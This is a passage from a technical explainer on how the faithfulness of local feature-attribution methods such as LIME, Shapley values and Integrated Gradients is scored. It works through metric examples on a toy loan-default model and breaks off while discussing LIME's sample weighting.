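# Faithfulness metrics for local feature-attribution explanations, and how they fail

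## What is a local feature attribution, and what would make it faithful?

A local feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by assigning each feature of a single input a number for how much it contributed to that output. For a bank's model that has refused a loan, the features might be the applicant's income, debts and years of credit history, and the attribution might attribute most of the refusal to the debts. For an image classifier the features are pixels or patches, and for a text classifier they are words. "Local" distinguishes these explanations from global ones, which describe how a model uses its features across a whole dataset.

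People use attributions as evidence about why a model gave a particular output. A developer may use one to trace an error to a spurious cue. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and official guidance on the rule requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo that uses feature attribution to pick the reasons. An explanation used as evidence about a model has to be true of that model. Researchers call this property faithfulness, and faithfulness metrics attempt to measure it.

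### The parts of an explanation

An attribution explains a single number, the **model score**. For a classifier, this is usually the probability of the predicted class or its log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability). Kumar and Chandran (2021) show in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that the most important feature, and even the sign of a feature's contribution, can change when one explains the same model's log-odds or accept-or-reject decision instead of its probability. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so one must also choose which part of the output to explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports that such choices change the attribution.

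The **attribution vector** lists one number per feature. The easiest case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a fixed coefficient $\beta_i$ and adds up the results. The product $\beta_i x_i$ is then a reasonable attribution for feature $i$. But as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, this attribution is implicitly relative to an input where $x_i$ is zero.

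That zero is a **reference**, the value or input that stands in for a feature when someone "removes" it. Most models need one because they cannot run with a feature missing. Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of reference can matter, using a linear model that takes height, weight and gender. They write the model in two equivalent ways, coding "male" as 0 in the first and as 1 in the second. For the same man and the same prediction, an all-zeros reference gives gender an attribution of 0 under the first coding and −10 under the second. Using the average person as the reference removes the discrepancy, but it compares the man with someone half male and half female, whom no dataset contains.

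A **rationale** is an explanation that gives only a subset of the features, presented as the ones that mattered, without numbers. The usual way to get one from an attribution vector is the **top-k rule**, which keeps the $k$ features with the highest attributions. If five words have attributions of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.2 and $k$ is 2, the rationale consists of the first two words. Because the rule discards the values, two quite different vectors can produce the same rationale.

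### How the common methods get their numbers

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 explanation methods all simulate removing features and measure the effect on the model. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which output they measure and how they summarise the effect.

Occlusion is the most direct version. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A large drop marked an important region. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply cut the probability of "Pomeranian" and changed the network's top label to "tennis ball".

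Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a company's profit among its employees, given the profit that each possible crew would make. With features in place of employees, a feature's value is its average effect on the score as one adds the features in every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

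Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so for most models people estimate the sum.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many copies of the input with features switched off at random, for instance by deleting words or greying out image patches. It records the model's score for each copy and fits a linear model to these scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of this linear model, called a local surrogate, are the attribution vector.

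KernelSHAP uses a LIME-style regression to estimate Shapley values. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that one particular set of weights makes the regression's coefficients equal to the Shapley values. KernelSHAP runs that regression on a sample of on-and-off patterns, which lets it estimate every feature's value at once.

Gradient methods use the model's derivatives instead of testing it on altered inputs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in that pixel. One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for every pixel in the map.

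A plain gradient fails where the score has flattened out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its one input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although that input is the only reason the output isn't 0. Their method, Integrated Gradients, which they set out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a reference $x'$ to the input $x$:

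$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The results sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the score at the input and the score at the reference.

Selection methods output a rationale directly rather than numerical scores, usually using a trained selector network. Covert and colleagues classify L2X, REAL-X and INVASE as selection methods.

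### What faithfulness means

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. A faithful local attribution must therefore accurately describe the model's behaviour on the particular input being explained. If a feature matters greatly across a dataset but plays no part in that prediction, a faithful local attribution gives it a score of zero.

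We can check whether an explanation is accurate only if its meaning is definite, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither a rationale nor an attribution vector determines how it should be read. Suppose a film review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and either word alone would lead a classifier to call the review negative. The rationale "awful" is correct if it means that this word is sufficient for the prediction, but wrong if it means that the prediction depends on the word, because the classifier would still call the review negative without it.

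Plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation, is one of three properties that are easy to confuse with faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because a sensible-looking explanation would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is most dangerous when someone acts on it, as when a judge relies on a false account of why a model rates a defendant likely to reoffend.

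The gap also appears in experiments. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies models trained with extra objectives that act on their explanations, in a controlled setting with a planted shortcut (a cue that predicts the label but isn't part of the task). The objectives that most improved plausibility were not the one that most reduced reliance on the shortcut, so a more plausible explanation was not evidence that the model relied less on it.

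Stability means getting the same explanation from a second run of a sampling method or from a retrained model. Stability is reasonable to want, but a method can be stable because its output doesn't depend on the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same after someone randomises the model's weights.

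Stability and faithfulness sometimes conflict. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers pairs of features that carry the same information and play symmetric roles, so that one training run produces a model that relies more on the first feature and the next produces one that relies more on the second. A ranking that always puts the same feature first is stable, but it is wrong for half of the trained models. Averaging attributions over many trained models restores stability by ranking the two features equally, but that tie describes the population of models, not the single model the bank used to refuse the loan.

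Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. When it mislabelled a husky as a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow, correctly identifying the source of the error. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw explanations of this kind and 3 did afterwards.

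"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a text classifier that told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed its predictions to words like "Posting" and "Host". The training data suggests that the classifier did rely on such words, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those were labeled atheism. Anyone who judged the explanation by the model's accuracy would have concluded that LIME was wrong.

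### Why there is usually no answer key

Outside specially built test cases, nobody knows the true contribution of each feature, so an attribution can't be graded by comparing it with the true values. This problem isn't limited to large networks. It arises even in a model whose score is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$. If the input is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and the reference is zero for both, there is exactly one point of score to explain.

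| Method | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 1 | 1 |

On the straight line from the reference to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so only changes in $x_1$ move the score, and Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit. The Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the features. The first feature added leaves the score unchanged and the second raises it by the full point, so each gets half. Occlusion sets one feature to zero and leaves the other, which reduces the score to zero in both cases, so each feature gets full credit. The true contributions are undefined even though the model is fully known. Sundararajan and colleagues, who used this function to compare their method with Shapley values, conceded that preferring one result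 over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

Shapley values also depend on what it means to "remove" a feature. One can replace the feature with a fixed reference value, average over values drawn from all the data (the marginal approach), or average over values drawn only from cases that match the features still present (the conditional approach). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the marginal and conditional approaches agree only when the features are statistically independent, which real features seldom are.

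Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an example where the approaches disagree sharply. A model computes $y^2$ and never reads a second feature, $x$. In nearly all the data $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, but one rare record has both equal to 5. Under the conditional approach, learning that $x$ is 5 reveals that $y$ is 5 too, which raises the expected score from about 2.5 to 25. The unused feature therefore receives half of the 22.5-point difference. With a fixed reference or the marginal approach, it receives nothing. They also trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but the conditional approach gave those seven non-zero attributions. Such attributions would badly mislead an auditor checking whether a lender's model reads a forbidden feature, though someone asking which facts about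 a patient are informative about the model's prediction might find them reasonable.

Human judgement cannot supply the missing ground truth about which features a model used. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need explanations, and that human labels record what a model should have used. Sundararajan and colleagues make a similar point about boxes people draw around objects in photographs. An image network may recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf under it, and an attribution that includes the leaf is then correct but scores lower when compared with a box around the butterfly.

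*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that nobody can watch a model's decision process directly, so faithfulness has to be tested through proxies, and every measure of it rests on its own assumptions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes some of those assumptions in its definition, which makes an attribution faithful relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance. The attribution's numbers must predict the observed effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the interventions must produce the kind of inputs the model was trained on.

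The two-input model shows why such a definition needs both the list of interventions and the tolerance. Setting $x_1$, $x_2$, or both to zero lowers the output by one point in each case. If we add the values of the removed inputs, occlusion matches the drop for each single removal but not for the double one, while the Shapley values match only the double one. No pair of values can match all three drops, because each value would have to be one and their sum would then be two.

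Jacovi and Goldberg expected failures like this from every method, because an explanation simplifies the model and there is always some input where the simplification is wrong. They proposed measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs, rather than labeling it faithful or unfaithful. A method might then be good enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but useless for question answering.

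## How is faithfulness scored?

With no known correct explanation to compare against, researchers score an explanation by altering the input, running the model again and comparing the result with what the explanation implies. Removal tests use only which features the explanation selects or how it ranks them. They remove the top-ranked features, or all the others, and record how much the model's score changes. A second family of metrics compares the attribution values themselves with the sizes of the observed changes.

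### A loan with one interaction

A small example is enough to work through all of these metrics by hand. It adapts a case from Shanklin and colleagues, in which a model predicts default from four marks against a loan applicant: a short credit history (H), high utilisation, meaning that the applicant has already borrowed most of their available credit (U), a delinquency, or missed payment (D), and several recent credit inquiries (Q). The short history and the high utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5 regardless of the rest of the file:

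$$s = 4HU + 3D + 2.5Q$$

The applicant has all four factors at 1, which gives a score of 9.5. The reference is an applicant with all four at 0 and a score of 0, so removing a factor means setting it to 0. Two attribution vectors compete to explain the 9.5:

| | H | U | D | Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| One-at-a-time | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |

The one-at-a-time vector comes from occlusion. Removing either H or U alone lowers the score by 4, so each gets the full 4. The Shapley values split those 4 points between the two.

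If the lender had to give two reasons for a refusal and chose the factors with the two largest Shapley values, it would name the delinquency and the inquiries. Shanklin and colleagues object that correcting H or U alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors, and that an applicant whose utilisation had been misreported would get no hint to check it. They also give a case against the one-at-a-time vector. If the penalty applied whenever *either* H or U was present, removing only one would leave the penalty in place, and that vector would attribute none of it to either.

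### Removing the features an explanation names

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting passages, proposed a pair of removal tests for rationales. **Comprehensiveness** is the drop in the model score after removing the rationale $R$ from the input:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R})$$

A higher value is better, because it means that the model needed the named features. **Sufficiency** is the drop after removing everything except the rationale:

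$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(x_{R})$$

A lower sufficiency score is better, since it means that the named features support the prediction on their own. The name can mislead readers of results tables, because a high score means that the rationale is insufficient.

To score an attribution vector, the top-k rule is used to turn it into a rationale. With k = 1, the Shapley vector gives D and the one-at-a-time vector gives H or U, which tie. Removing D lowers the model's score by 3 points and removing H lowers it by 4, so the one-at-a-time vector does better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only D leaves a score of 3, a drop of 6.5. Keeping only H leaves a score of 0, a drop of the full 9.5, because H has no effect without U. The Shapley vector therefore does better on sufficiency. Such a reversal is expected because the two metrics test different interpretations of the same rationale.

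The result also depends on how many features the explanation may name:

| Features named | Comprehensiveness, Shapley | Comprehensiveness, one-at-a-time | Sufficiency, Shapley | Sufficiency, one-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | **4** | **6.5** | 9.5 |
| 2 | **5.5** | 4 | **4** | 5.5 |
| 3 | **9.5** | 7 | 4 | **2.5** |

The better score of each pair is in bold. With two features named, the Shapley vector scores better on both metrics. The two named from the one-at-a-time vector are H and U, and removing both causes no larger drop than removing the first alone. With three features named, each vector again scores better on one metric, but not the same one as in the first row.

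For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues set $k$ to the average length of the passages that people had marked. They also averaged the score across the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, so that the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

Both metrics can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means removing the features that supposedly drove the model's prediction made it more confident in that prediction. A negative sufficiency means the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, LIME's rationales had an average sufficiency of −0.079.

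Neither metric has an absolute scale, so DeYoung and colleagues scored random rankings of the tokens for comparison. Random rankings had an average sufficiency of 0.330 on film reviews and 0.487 on e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A sufficiency of 0.4 would be worse than chance on film reviews but better than chance on e-SNLI.

The results also depend on the choice of model score. DeYoung and colleagues used the probability of the predicted class, while the loan example uses log-odds to keep the arithmetic simple. Converted to probabilities, the applicant's score is 0.9999, and the two comprehensiveness values shrink from 3 and 4 to about 0.001 and 0.004. The sufficiency values become 0.05 and 0.50. The winner of each single comparison stays the same, because a higher log-odds always means a higher probability. Averaging over several comparisons can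 produce a different winner, because on the probability scale the average depends almost entirely on the removals that push a confident model towards 50%.

### Scoring the whole ranking

One can avoid choosing $k$ by removing the features one after another and following the score all the way down. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, did this for heatmaps of images. They ranked small regions by the heatmap's values, overwrote them in order from the most relevant, and averaged the drop in the score over the steps. This average is the **area over the perturbation curve** (AOPC):

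$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[s(x) - s(x^{(k)})\bigr]$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals and $L$ is the number of steps. A higher value is better, because a good ranking makes the score fall early. Samek and colleagues removed each 9-by-9-pixel region by filling it with random values, reasoning that a region is highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times per ranking to even out the randomness.

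**Deletion and insertion curves** come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko's *RISE* (2018). As Shanklin and colleagues describe them, the deletion curve plots the score as pixels are set to zero in order of attributed importance, and a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion curve starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better. The two curves use different references, black for deletion and blur for insertion.

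In the loan example, the Shapley order is D, Q, H, U and the one-at-a-time order is H, U, D, Q. Each deletion curve has five points, from the full application to the empty one:

| Removal order | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Mean (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| D, Q, H, U (Shapley) | 9.5, 6.5, 4, 0, 0 | 4.0 |
| H, U, D, Q (one-at-a-time) | 9.5, 5.5, 5.5, 2.5, 0 | 4.6 |
| H, D, Q, U | 9.5, 5.5, 2.5, 0, 0 | **3.5** |

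The AOPC over all four removals is 9.5 minus these means, so it ranks the three orders identically. Stopping early, as Samek and colleagues did, changes the ranking. After one removal, the AOPC is 1.5 for the Shapley order and 2 for the one-at-a-time order, so the one-at-a-time order ranks higher.

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) saw a crossover of this kind in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but from about 20 pixels on, removing those that Integrated Gradients ranked highest had the larger effect. They took this to mean that occlusion better captures the effect of each pixel on its own, while Integrated Gradients better captures the combined effect of many pixels.

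The order in the last row of the table ties with its mirror image (U, D, Q, H) for the lowest mean of all 24 possible orders. Removing H also removes the joint penalty, so removing U afterwards achieves nothing and is best left until last. But H and U play exactly the same role in the formula. An applicant given this order, which scores best on the deletion curve, would be told that their credit history matters most and their utilisation least. No attribution vector that gives H and U equal values can produce this order.

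On the insertion curve, no order beats the Shapley order, which has a five-point mean of 4.7. The mean is 4.1 for the one-at-a-time order and 3.6 for the order that won on deletion. Restoring H first gains nothing if U is restored last.

### Adding noise to the features

OpenXAI, a benchmark for explanations that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2022, has its own pair of removal tests. They add random noise to features instead of deleting them. The **prediction gap on important features** (PGI) is the average size of the change in the score after adding noise to the top $k$ features. The **prediction gap on unimportant features** (PGU) does the same for all the others:

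$$\text{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\bigl|s(x) - s(x')\bigr|,\quad x' = x \text{ with noise on the top } k$$

$$\text{PGU}_k = \mathbb{E}\bigl|s(x) - s(x')\bigr|,\quad x' = x \text{ with noise on the rest}$$

A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. The reported figures are the areas under the curves of PGI and PGU as $k$ varies. Both metrics use the absolute change in the score, so a rise counts as much as a fall, whereas only a fall raises comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues specify Gaussian noise for continuous features.

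PGU resembles sufficiency in that both disturb the features that the explanation left out, but the two can disagree. If the four factors in the loan example are continuous, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and $k$ is 1, then PGI is about 0.24 for the Shapley vector and 0.32 for the one-at-a-time vector, and PGU is about 0.49 and 0.45, respectively. The one-at-a-time vector scores better on both, although it scored worse on sufficiency.

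This is because small noise never takes a factor near 0. It only probes the model's slopes around the applicant, which are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, the same values as the one-at-a-time vector. Sufficiency, by contrast, sets the other factors to 0, where the interaction disappears. A noise-based score therefore describes the model's behaviour at the distance the noise covers, and readers need to know that distance to interpret the score.

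### Do the numbers add up?

Removal tests use attribution values only to rank the features. If the Shapley vector gave D a value of 300 instead of 3, every score so far would stay the same. The second family of metrics would detect this error, with one exception described below, because it compares the attributions of the replaced features with the resulting change in the model's output. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, groups these metrics together in its catalogue of explanation metrics.

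The simplest check is whether the attributions sum to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the reference:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = s(x) - s(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues called this property **completeness**. The Shapley vector has it, since 2 + 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5, but the one-at-a-time vector does not, since it sums to 13.5.

Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy the equation by construction. Sarpong and Commey describe completeness as a theorem about such a method, which holds regardless of the dataset or architecture. For these methods, the check can reveal a mistake in the computation, such as using too few steps to approximate an integral. But it can't show that the credit went to the right features, because a vector that attributes all 9.5 points to the inquiries also passes.

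Checking completeness is more informative for a method that satisfies it only under certain conditions. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from the reference back through a network layer by layer, was designed to satisfy completeness, but Ancona and colleagues show that it fails to do so in networks that multiply signals together, as many recurrent networks do.

Ancona and colleagues extended completeness to smaller sets of features. An attribution vector satisfies **Sensitivity-n** if, for every set $S$ of exactly $n$ features, the attributions in the set sum to the drop from removing it:

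$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S}) \quad\text{for all } S \text{ with } |S| = n$$

When $n$ is the total number of features, this is completeness. When $n$ is 1, occlusion always passes because its attributions are the single-feature drops. In the loan example, the one-at-a-time vector passes for $n=1$ and the Shapley vector passes for $n=4$, but neither passes for $n=2$ or $n=3$.

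No attribution method would fix this in general, because one number per feature can't capture the joint effect of two features. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they compared, including occlusion, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, satisfy the property for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly, in which case they all produce the same attributions.

### Correlating predicted and observed changes

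Since exact agreement is out of reach, Ancona and colleagues measured the correlation between the two sides of the equation. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the observed drops, then averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs. They repeated this with $n$ running from 1 to about 80% of the features. In every experiment, occlusion's correlation was perfect for single features and declined as the sets grew. For a very shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods had near-perfect correlations at almost every set size, which suggests that the network mostly added up the contributions of individual words.

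Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, turned the same idea into a single score by fixing the size of the sets. Their **faithfulness correlation** is

$$\text{corr}_{S:\,|S|=n}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

A score of 1 is best, and a negative score means that features with larger attributions tend to cause smaller drops. Ancona and colleagues always replaced features with zero, whereas Bhatt and colleagues do not specify a replacement value but mention the training-data average as one option.

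With sets of one feature, the observed drops in the loan example are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. The one-at-a-time vector matches them exactly, so its correlation is 1. The Shapley vector gives its lowest values to the two features with the largest drops, and its correlation is −0.75. With sets of two, the correlations are 0.45 for Shapley and −0.34 for one-at-a-time. The one-at-a-time correlation is negative because of the pair H and U, for which the vector predicts a drop of 8 points, the largest of the six pairs, when the actual drop is 4, the smallest.

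One pair affects the correlation so much that sampling is risky. Bhatt and colleagues drew sets at random and warned that the estimate might be inaccurate. If a sample contained the other five pairs but not H and U, the correlation would rise from −0.34 to 1 for the one-at-a-time vector and fall from 0.45 to −0.49 for the Shapley vector.

Real applications sample a much smaller fraction of the possible sets. BEExAI's *Metrics*, the documentation of a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, gives a default of 20 draws, each replacing 20% of the features. For a table with 50 columns, that is 20 sets out of about 10 billion. These draws could easily miss a few interactions like the one between H and U, so a correlation is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the set size and number of draws.

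Correlation also ignores scale. Doubling every attribution doesn't change it. Neither does adding the same amount to each one, because every set contains the same number of features and so every sum rises equally. A vector of 102, 102, 103 and 102.5 gets the same correlations as the Shapley vector. Faithfulness correlation therefore tests relative sizes, and a method can do well on it even if its numbers are very poor predictions of the score.

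### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error, which does penalise numbers of the wrong size. They also allowed any change to the input, where earlier tests had set features to one fixed value. If $I$ is the amount subtracted from each feature, drawn from a distribution that the evaluator chooses, then **infidelity** is

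$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The first term is the drop the attribution vector predicts, and the second is the actual drop in the model's output. Lower scores are better, and 0 means every predicted drop was exact.

The formula multiplies each attribution by the change in the feature, so attributions should be per unit of change, but many methods report total contributions. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of an investor's capital, which multiplies a first investment of \$100,000 by 1.05 and a second of \$1,000 by 10. The second matters about ten times as much per dollar, but the first contributes more in total, \$105,000 compared with \$10,000. Using these totals in the infidelity formula would multiply by the dollar amounts twice. In the loan example, every factor changes by 1, so the two kinds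 of attribution are equal.

If one replaces a single randomly chosen factor, the one-at-a-time vector has an infidelity of 0. The Shapley vector is 2 points short for H, 2 short for U and exact for the others, so its infidelity is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2. If one replaces all four factors together, the Shapley vector predicts 9.5 and is exact. The one-at-a-time vector predicts 13.5, which is 4 too many, and has an infidelity of 16. The intermediate sizes fill in the picture:

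| Factors replaced together | Infidelity, Shapley | Infidelity, one-at-a-time | Correlation, Shapley | Correlation, one-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | **0** | −0.75 | **1** |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 | **0.45** | −0.34 |
| 3 | **2** | 8 | **0.95** | −0.92 |
| 4 | **0** | 16 | undefined | undefined |

Only one set contains all four factors, so a correlation can't be computed for sets of that size. For pairs, the two vectors have the same infidelity but different correlations. The Shapley vector has four errors of 2 points and the one-at-a-time vector has one error of 4 points, so the squared errors add up to 16 for both.

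Yeh and colleagues worked out which attribution vector has the lowest possible infidelity for a given distribution of changes. It is the least-squares solution

$$\phi^* = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[II^\top]\bigr)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,(s(x) - s(x-I))\bigr]$$

and for particular choices of $I$ it reproduces familiar methods:

- Replacing one feature at a time makes occlusion optimal.
- Changing one feature by a vanishingly small amount makes the plain gradient optimal.
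- Replacing random sets of features with the probabilities that KernelSHAP uses as weights makes Shapley values optimal. These weights grow without limit for the full set, which forces the attributions to sum to the whole difference.
- Replacing all the features every time makes any vector with completeness optimal. The matrix in the formula then has no inverse, so there is no unique solution, and the vector that credits everything to the inquiries has an infidelity of 0.

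The choice of distribution therefore determines which method can score best. Yeh and colleagues present this as a strength, because one can choose the changes that matter for an application and derive the explanation that best predicts their effects. For images, they argue that removing scattered pixels is fairly meaningless because the surrounding pixels still carry nearly all the information, so they remove whole squares instead. BEExAI uses Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the average distance between pairs of points in the dataset.

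These choices make published infidelity values hard to compare, and so do the units. Infidelity is in squared units of the model score, so if one model's scores are twice as large as another's, an explanation that is equally good in relative terms will have four times the infidelity.

### Scoring a local surrogate

For methods like LIME, one can also score how well the local surrogate fits. If $g$ is the surrogate and $w(z)$ is the weight of sample $z$, the squared disagreement is

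$$\frac{\sum_z w(z)\,\bigl(s(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2}{\sum_z w(z)}$$

Lower is better. LIME itself minimises this error when it fits the surrogate, while keeping the surrogate simple. Dividing the disagreement by the weighted variance of the model's scores and subtracting the result from 1 gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that the surrogate reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z w(z)\,(s(z) - g(z))^2}{\sum_z w(z)\,(s(z) - \bar{s})^2}$$

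Here $\bar{s}$ is the weighted mean score. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means a fit no better than always predicting $\bar{s}$.

Yeh and colleagues distinguish metrics that compare the function's values from their own metric, infidelity, which compares differences. The two kinds differ only in how they treat the surrogate's constant term. A surrogate can get the applicant's own score wrong if that improves the fit elsewhere. If it must match that score exactly, the squared disagreement equals the infidelity for the same samples and weights.

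When the 16 on-and-off patterns in the loan example are weighted equally, the best linear surrogate has a constant of −1 and coefficients of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, the same as the Shapley vector. It is off by exactly 1 point on all 16 scores, including the applicant's, which it predicts as 8.5. Its $R^2$ is 0.85, compared with 0.56 for a surrogate with the one-at-a-time coefficients and the best constant for them.

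Now suppose the weights are so concentrated that only the applicant and the four patterns with one factor removed count, each equally. With the model and the vectors unchanged, the best surrogate has the one-at-a-time coefficients and an $R^2$ of 1, while the Shapley coefficients get 0.56.

The perfect score in the second case is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a linear surrogate for four factors has five parameters (four coefficients and a constant) and had only five scores to fit. It would have fitted them perfectly however nonlinear the model was, so an $R^2$ of 1 on so few effective samples doesn't show whether the surrogate describes the model anywhere else.

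## Why does sampling around an input give a badly conditioned fit?

The surrogate that scored a perfect $R^2$ on five loan files was fitted to the applicant's own file and the four versions of it with one factor removed. LIME samples at random, and with 20 features instead of four it will hardly ever draw a file that close to the original. If it also gives very little weight to anything farther away, the regression has almost no data to fit, so its coefficients come out close to zero or change with the random seed.

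### LIME step by step

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, analyse the image version of LIME, which works as follows:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into $d$ patches of similar pixels. These are the features.
2. LIME draws $n$ patterns of ones and zeros, tossing a fair coin for each patch.
3. It turns each pattern $z$ into an image by keeping the patches marked 1 and overwriting those marked 0 with a reference, such as the patch's average colour.
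4. It runs the model on each image and records the score $s(z)$.
5. It gives each sample the weight $w(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$. Here $D$ is the distance between the pattern and the all-ones pattern of the original image, and $\sigma$ is the **kernel width**.
6. It fits a linear surrogate with coefficients $\phi$ by weighted ridge regression:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(z_i)\bigl(s(z_i) - \phi^\top z_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

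The first term is the weighted squared error. The second, the ridge penalty, increases with the size of the coefficients and guarantees a unique solution even when the samples don't determine one. Its strength $\lambda$ is 1 by default.

The version for tables differs mainly in step 2. According to LIME's documentation, this version draws numerical features from a normal distribution with the training data's mean and spread. By default, it then sorts the values into quartiles, and a feature counts as "on" when its new value falls in the same quartile as the original.

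### How the weights collapse

With Euclidean distance, $D^2$ is the number of patches switched off, so each patch switched off multiplies the weight by $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$. Tan and colleagues give the example of an image with 20 patches and a kernel width $\sigma$ of 0.25, LIME's default for images. A sample with one patch off then has a weight of $e^{-16}$, or about $10^{-7}$, and a typical sample, with ten off, has a weight of about $10^{-70}$.

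Random draws usually miss the samples that would carry some weight. Of the 1,048,576 possible patterns, only 21 have at most one patch off, so the chance of drawing one is about $2\times10^{-5}$. LIME's default of 1,000 draws contains 0.02 such samples on average, and even the 16,384 draws that Tan and colleagues use for one illustration contain only 0.33. The closest pattern among 1,000 draws usually has three or four patches off and a weight of $10^{-21}$ or less.

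The **effective sample size** expresses this as a count of equally weighted samples:

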